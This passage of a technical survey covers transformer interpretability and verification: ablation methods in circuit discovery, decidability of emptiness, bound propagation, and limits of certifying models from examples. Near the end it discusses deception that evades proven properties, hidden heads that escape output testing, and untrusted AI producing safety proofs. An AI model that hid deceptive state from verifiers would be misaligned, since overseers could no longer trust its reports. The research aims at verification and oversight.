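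Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation changes what a circuit has to do. Setting activity to zero also removes the signal that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the part that produces it. Replacing activity with its average over similar sentences keeps that signal, so the circuit only has to choose the right name.

The problem persists even when the program is known. In a Tracr network that calculates the share of letters so far that are x, the attention head needs the letters' positions. These are the same for every input, so swapping in activity from another input changes nothing, and the connection that carries them seems unnecessary. But setting that activity to zero removes the positions, which makes the connection seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had graded three circuit-finding methods against the result from zeroing, although the methods themselves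 used swaps. When graded against the result from swapping, all three were perfect. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues also recovered the circuits of two compiled models exactly.

Deleting everything outside a circuit at once can also hide nodes that matter, as a second commenter on Drori's work pointed out. Suppose the circuit adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and two nodes outside it add 3 and −3. Deleting both leaves the score at 1, so neither seems to matter, but deleting only the first lowers the score to −2. The commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which outside nodes to delete to raise the loss as much as possible. Deleting random subsets is a milder version of this test. An adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so in the commenter's own work it has to choose the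 same nodes for a whole batch of inputs.

| Method | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Replace with zero | Zero may be far from any normal value, so the model can fail for unrelated reasons |
| Add random noise to the input vectors | The same, and the outputs become noisy |
| Replace with an average | The circuit can omit anything that is constant across the inputs, and the score depends on which inputs one averages |
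| Swap in activity from another input | The circuit can omit anything the two inputs share, and the swap favors the other input's answer |
| Delete random subsets | Harmful combinations may be too rare to come up |
| Delete an adversarial subset | A faithful circuit can fail because of noise |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component with the constant that increases the loss least. This produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. Given Drori's results, however, small size and low loss are not enough to show that a circuit is faithful.

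### One task, many circuits

A circuit that passes an ablation test may still not be very specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for circuits behind six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 examples and kept the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits. They then ablated each task's circuit and measured how much performance fell on all six tasks.

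| Circuits made of | Share of each example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The first kind of circuit is stable, but mostly because it contains the same MLPs whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but they change from example to example.

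These figures come from one extraction method. When Li and Subramani used a second method, its circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 with the first method's circuits for the same task, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit). The first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Anyone who presents a small set of heads as the circuit for a task should also report how removing those heads affects other tasks.

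Comparisons between models are just as fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of short logical proofs. To test whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero use the same attention heads, they ranked each model's heads by number of connections in the extracted circuit and compared the top ten. The overlap was 0.666, equivalent to about eight shared heads.

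Most of this overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software picked whichever came first in its numbering, so both lists tended to contain the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A comparison of groups of connections gave 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

Other findings were more robust. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different earlier versions, and the models ranked in the same order by circuit size when the extraction was repeated or varied. They also found nodes that a sparse model uses for proofs that combine several rules but not for single-rule proofs. Removing these nodes reduced accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed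 above 99%. This is good evidence that the nodes have a specific role, although they clearly matter more for some proofs than others.

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance. Repeating the extraction is a useful check, but the overlap between runs also needs to be compared with chance. Two extractions from one sparse model overlapped by about 0.8, only slightly more than the roughly 0.76 for random circuits of the same size.

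### When the program is the model

Many of these doubts arise because the account and the model are separate. In a Transformer Program, the printed code computes exactly what the model computes, so obtaining it requires no pruning. The code can succeed at a nonsense task only if the model does too. The code's matching rules are the model's attention patterns, its variables have the same values as the model's, and it gives the same answers on unfamiliar inputs. The mixing that Meister and colleagues found is also less of a problem, because each head copies one named variable and the code shows how earlier lines computed it.

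Draye and colleagues' models with sparse attention are an intermediate case. A closed link passes on nothing, so researchers don't need to decide how to ablate it. They still have to make that decision for the open links and heads when they test which ones carry out a particular task.

The same decision arises for exact programs that are too long to read in full. Lee and colleagues explained an error in their frequency-ranking program by leaving out one count, which is an ablation. Setting the count to its average value instead might have suggested a different explanation. The x network shows that knowing every line of a program is not enough to determine which parts belong to the circuit for a task.

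The guarantee also covers only the final discrete model and an exact conversion. It does not cover the soft model from earlier in training, which can behave very differently. It also does not cover formulas fitted to a network's inputs and outputs, as in the Discrete Transformer, or programs that match a model on 90% of random inputs. Such formulas and programs need the same tests on new inputs as any other account.

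Finally, people usually explain a model with a summary of the code rather than the code itself, and that summary can be false even when the code is exact. For example, Lee and colleagues' histogram program can never output a seven, so the summary "it counts how often each token occurs" is not quite true.

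## Proving properties of a transformer for every input

An exact program for a model can still do something its designer did not want, as Lee and colleagues' histogram program does with a list of seven 4s. Formal verification aims to rule out such behavior with a proof that covers every input in a defined set. Unique-hard attention makes such proofs possible in principle, but they take an extremely large amount of computation in the worst cases. The limited precision of ordinary computer arithmetic has a similar effect.

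### From a property to a search

To verify a model, one writes the property in a precise language, translates the model into the same language, and searches for an input that violates the property. The search should end with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) point out in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that almost all such tasks contain the simpler question of whether a model accepts any input at all. Theorists call this the emptiness problem, because it means deciding whether the set of accepted inputs is empty. Suppose a model should accept a file only if a value follows every key. To verify this, we add a test for keys without values and check that no input passes both the model and the test. The same question can help explain a spam filter. A set of suspicious words guarantees rejection if the filter accepts no message that contains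 all of them.

A verification method is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it can prove every true one. Testing on examples is not sound, because the examples may not include an input that violates the property.

### A proof about (ab)+

Take the two-layer unique-hard model that recognizes (ab)+, and suppose we want to prove that it never accepts a string with two a's in a row. The model's LTL formula, as before, is

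$$Y = Q_b \wedge \neg E \wedge \neg(\top \text{ since } E)$$

where *E* marks an error (a double a, or a b without an a right before it). Let *D* mark only the double a's. A string that violates the property would have to satisfy

$$V = Y \wedge (D \vee (\top \text{ since } D))$$

No string containing a double a makes *Y* true. Every double a is an error, so *Y* is false if one occurs before the last position. If one occurs at the last position, the string ends in a, and *Y* is false because it requires a final b.

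A computer can reach the same result without any insight. It considers all strings at once by tracking only what the formula depends on, which in this case is the last letter, whether an error has occurred and whether aa has occurred. That leaves six situations:

| Situation | After another a | After another b |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing read yet | 2 | 4 |
| 2. No error, last letter a | 6 | 3 |
| 3. No error, last letter b | 2 | 4 |
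| 4. Error but no aa, last letter b | 5 | 4 |
| 5. Error but no aa, last letter a | 6 | 4 |
| 6. Error and aa | 6 | 6 |

The model accepts only in situation 3, and a string in situation 3 never contains aa, so no accepted string contains aa. Checking twelve table entries is therefore enough to prove the property for infinitely many strings. If we had claimed that no accepted string contains three a's, the same kind of search would have found the counterexample ababab.

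A proof about the formula also applies to the model because the translation is exact. An exact translation exists for any unique-hard transformer whose only position information comes from masks, which restrict each head to earlier or later tokens. Each head copies at most one vector instead of blending several. If the input alphabet has two letters, each position starts with one of two possible vectors. With one head per layer, the first layer combines a position's own vector with one of these two or with nothing, which gives at most 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities. The next layer allows at most 6 × 7 = 42, and the one after that 42 × 43 = 1,806. These numbers do not depend on the length of the input, so a formula can list every case.

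The numbers grow quickly with depth. Yang and colleagues gave the first translation, which could produce a formula doubly exponential in the size of the model. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reduced this to a single exponential by showing that every number in the network needs only polynomially many bits. Even so, a stream with 100 binary entries has about $10^{30}$ possible states.

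### A small model that accepts only enormous inputs

Checking whether any string satisfies an LTL formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length. Because the formula can be exponentially longer than the model, checking a model this way can take exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. They showed that for unique-hard transformers, emptiness (whether a model accepts no strings) and equivalence (whether two models accept the same strings) are both EXPSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory exponential in the size of the input. Under standard assumptions, solving these problems takes doubly exponential time. For deterministic finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed list of states, the same two problems take only polynomial time.

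The proof constructs small models whose shortest accepted strings are astronomically long. It starts with a counter. Consider strings made of blocks, each with *N* bits, a symbol and a # sign, as in this example for *N* = 4:

```
0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# ... 1111b#
```

At every # sign, a head attends to the most recent # before it, and the model checks that the binary number has gone up by exactly 1. When a binary number goes up by 1, the 1s at the end become 0s, the 0 before them becomes a 1, and any bits further left stay the same, as in 0111 to 1000. The model's size grows only polynomially with *N*, but the shortest string it accepts has $2^N$ blocks, which is about 23 million characters for *N* = 20.

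The construction then arranges the blocks in rows. The bits serve as a column number, and a new row begins when the counter goes from all 1s back to all 0s. Another head attends to the most recent # with the same column number, which is in the previous row. The model can now check each symbol against its neighbors to the left and in the previous row. With suitable rules about which symbols may be neighbors, each row describes the memory of a simple computer with $2^N$ cells, one step later than the row before.

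The last part of the construction is a program for this computer. It treats the whole memory as one binary number, starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until every bit is 1. With $2^N$ bits of memory, this takes at least $2^{2^N}$ steps, and each step adds a row to the string.

| *N* | Bits in the large counter | Rows in the shortest accepted string, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
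| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

The full construction needs somewhat longer column numbers, but the model's size remains polynomial in *N*. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so nobody could write down a string that the model for *N* = 10 accepts, and no test could distinguish that model from one that rejects everything.

For some of these small models, even the shortest exact description in LTL is far too long to read. The shortest string that satisfies an LTL formula is at most exponentially longer than the formula, so a formula whose shortest string has $2^{2^N}$ rows must be exponentially long in $N$. An equivalent automaton would be doubly exponentially large in $N$, because an automaton has at least as many states as its shortest accepted string has letters.

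These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that training would produce such a model. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for types of transformer that cannot contain large counters and should therefore be easier to verify. In one type they found, every head looks only at earlier tokens and breaks ties to the left, which puts emptiness in NEXPTIME. This is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and researchers generally believe it is smaller than EXPSPACE. But models of this type cannot recognize (ab)+.

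### Does hard attention make the difference?

For some other transformers, no algorithm can solve the emptiness problem in every case. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Counting Power of Transformers* for models with only two layers, no position information and no masks. The attention heads in these models give every token equal weight, so softmax and average-hard attention behave identically.

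The proof turns equations into transformers. Take the equation

$$x^2 = 2y^2 + 7$$

and let *x* be the number of a's in a string and *y* the number of b's. The string "aaab" plus an end marker has five tokens. A head that averages over all of them can compute the share of a's, 3/5. An MLP keeps this value at the a's and replaces it with 0 everywhere else, and a second head averages again:

$$\frac{3}{5} \cdot \frac{3}{5} = \frac{9}{25}$$

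This is $x^2$ divided by the square of the length. The same method gives 1/25 for $y^2$. The end marker occurs exactly once, so it gives 1/25 for the number 1. Since 9/25 = 2/25 + 7/25, the model accepts the string. A model built the same way for $x^2 = 2y^2 + 3$ accepts no string, because that equation has no solution in whole numbers.

A person can work out the answer in both cases, but no algorithm can decide, for every such polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. An algorithm that solved the emptiness problem for these transformers could be used to decide whether any such equation has a solution, so no such algorithm exists. Two layers are enough because one can rewrite any polynomial equation as a system of equations with no powers higher than two.

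*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* extends the result to C-RASP programs with two levels of counting. These programs can be only a few lines long and easy to read, yet no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a program accepts at least one input. Legibility therefore doesn't guarantee that a property can be checked automatically.

All these proofs need numbers that become more precise as the input grows. The model for the equation has to distinguish values that differ by one millionth when the input has 1,000 tokens, and by $10^{-12}$ when it has a million. Real computers use a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that fixed precision makes emptiness decidable for both softmax and average-hard attention. With finitely many possible values, a network can distinguish only finitely many situations, so any very long accepted string must contain a stretch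 that can be removed without changing the answer. If the position embeddings repeat after a fixed number of tokens, the length of the removed stretch must be a multiple of that number so that the remaining tokens keep their embeddings. The shortest accepted string is therefore at most exponentially long in the size of the model, and an algorithm can in principle try every string up to that length.

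| Attention | Precision | Position information | Is emptiness decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard | Any fractions as weights | Masks only | Yes, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax or average-hard | Fixed | Repeating embeddings | Yes, in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or average-hard | Grows with the input | None | No, even with two layers |
| Average-hard | Grows with the input | Embeddings that contain the position number | No |

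Either hard attention or fixed precision can therefore make verification possible in principle. Unique-hard attention does so because it copies vectors, which keeps the set of possible vectors finite even with unlimited precision. This argument would fail if the embeddings contained the position number, which is different at every position. Fixed precision keeps the set finite under any attention rule. Every deployed model runs at fixed precision, so verifying it is decidable even without hard attention.

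Verification can still take a lot of computation at fixed precision. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange showed that emptiness is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME if the position embeddings can be arbitrary, and they call exact verification in that case practically intractable. Limiting input length also makes verification decidable for every transformer, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows about $10^{47}$ inputs of ten tokens.

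Because of floating-point rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note, so a proof holds only for a fixed order of operations. If the top two scores in a hard attention head are close, this difference could change which token scores highest, and a proof about one implementation might not hold for the same weights on a different chip.

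### Bounding the outputs of a softmax model

Practical tools usually avoid the general problem by verifying a narrow property for small changes to a given input. Their main method is bound propagation, which calculates a range for each value the network computes, layer by layer, through to the output.

Return to the head that scores four tokens at 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Suppose that small changes to the input can move each score by up to 0.1. The first token's weight is lowest when its own score falls to 1.9 and all the others rise by 0.1. Working out the extremes for each token gives these ranges:

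| Token | Value | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.459 | 0.559 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.268 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.095 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.057 | 0.083 |

If we multiply each weight by its value and add up the lowest and highest results separately, we find that the output must lie between 15.1 and 20.0. These bounds are sound but loose, because all four weights cannot be at their highest at the same time. The true range is 16.7 to 18.2, so the output always stays below 19, but we cannot prove this from the looser bounds. The next layer starts from this overly wide range and usually widens it further.

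Hard attention makes this calculation easy when the score gap is large enough. The first token leads by 0.5, and changing each score by up to 0.1 can reduce that lead only to 0.3, so the head still reads the first token and outputs exactly 10. If each score could change by 0.3, the second token might score higher, and the verifier would have to consider both 10 and 20. In a deep network where many heads have close scores, the number of combinations the verifier has to check could grow exponentially.

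More careful methods for softmax track how the numbers depend on each other. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), used such a method to prove that a classifier's output for a particular sentence stays the same when any of the sentence's words are replaced with synonyms. There can be far too many combinations to test one by one. But the proof covers only variations of one sentence, and it applies to a single classification rather than a long generated text.

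Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that the transformer verifiers they surveyed, including this one, are incomplete. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that transformers remain "largely out of reach" of practical verification, while tools for simpler networks have improved enough to be entered in an annual contest.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Understanding how a model works can make a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small softmax transformers that output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove the model's accuracy by running it on all of them. This requires no understanding of the model, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length.

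If we can explain how the model works, we can avoid checking many of these cases individually. Suppose the model's head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The main risk is then that smaller numbers take too much of the attention. If we can bound the resulting error for every pair of a largest number and a smaller one, we have 2,016 pairs to check instead of 16.8 million lists. The proof is shorter, but its bound is weaker because we assume the worst case for everything we did not calculate.

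Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. This offers a way to test an explanation without choosing how to ablate components, because an explanation that omits something important leads to a poor guarantee. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. The bound has to include each small deviation from the explanation at its worst possible value, and the total can make the bound useless even if the deviations mostly cancel out in practice.

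A discrete model with an exact program has no such noise, so one can verify the program directly. For the smallest models, trying every input is enough. A histogram program with six possible symbols has only 279,936 possible input lists of length seven, and trying them all would have found the error that the test set missed. The undecidability result means that no method can verify properties of every C-RASP program, but a method can still work often, and Jiang and colleagues verified a program for each of their benchmarks. If a program matches its transformer on only 90% of inputs, a property proved for the program may still fail in the transformer on the remaining 10%.

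### How many examples would be enough?

Testing would be easier than any of these proofs if a reasonable number of examples could show that a transformer computes the intended function. To find out how many are necessary, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, looked for the smallest set of inputs and correct outputs that rules out every other function the architecture can express.

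Verifying an average-hard transformer by testing it can require an impractical number of examples. Suppose a model computes the right function on strings of bits, and choose *t* positions in the string. For each of the $2^t$ patterns the bits at these positions can form, one can build an altered model that agrees with the original unless that pattern occurs, and then gives a fixed answer that is sometimes wrong. This takes one more head in the last layer, to detect the pattern, and six more dimensions in the residual stream. Each input contains only one of the patterns, so one example can rule out at most one altered model. With *t* = 40, ruling out all of them takes more than a trillion examples.

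Even if the number of mistakes allowed grows polynomially with the input's length, the number of examples required still grows exponentially. A fixed error rate is much easier to certify, but for 100-bit inputs, even a 1% rate allows about $10^{28}$ wrong answers.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for such errors in models that nobody had tampered with. They trained 150 transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two 10-bit numbers is correct. None made errors in the training and validation checks, which were each based on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, but ten failed on a larger test set, with a median of five errors each. No two of the ten failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would have exposed them all, but random sampling would have required about three million examples, or 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing the same. With 12-bit numbers, 44 of 150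 models had errors.

The theorem applies only to judging a model by its outputs. Someone who examines the weights may notice an extra head that activates only on a particular pattern, and a proof about the weights covers that pattern and every other. This is a strong argument for looking inside models, whichever attention rule they use, and it supports Sah's warning about hidden compiled components.

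### What would "honest" mean as a formula?

In the (ab)+ example, the property was as easy to write down as the model, but the properties people most want from a language model are harder to define. Bollig gives the example of a network that should label photographs of dogs as dogs. Nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels show a dog, and with such a definition the network would probably be unnecessary. One can instead define narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image do not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on a sensitive attribute.

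Honesty is even harder to define formally. One definition is that the model never asserts what it believes to be false. This requires a formula for what the model believes, which has to refer to its internal state, and there is no agreed way to write one. Requiring that the model never output a false statement would be worse, because it would count innocent mistakes as lies and need a formal definition of truth for everything the model might discuss.

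Discrete models could help a little because they can have named variables. If a program had a variable for "this claim is false", one could try to prove that the model never asserts a claim while that variable is 1. But the proof wouldn't show that the variable tracks what the model represents as false. That would have to be tested empirically, and in the Transformer Programs that people have read closely, variables often turned out to be rules of thumb. A model could satisfy the proven property and still deceive people by storing the relevant information somewhere else.

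Some researchers nevertheless see proofs as the best basis for safety. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that tests cannot provide enough assurance about systems more capable than people, because such a system might find a case that nobody tested. They also note that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful but untrusted AI could write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, simple checker could confirm the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes what this would require: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable in that model, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification.

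Critics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply the first two parts. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that a proof applies only to a description of the world, and that no description of something like human biology is complete or accurate enough to guarantee that an AI's actions will do no harm. The objection is strongest for broad goals such as honesty or avoiding harm. It is much weaker for a component with a narrow task, such as a calculator or a filter that must block every message in a certain format, because people can write and check its full specification.
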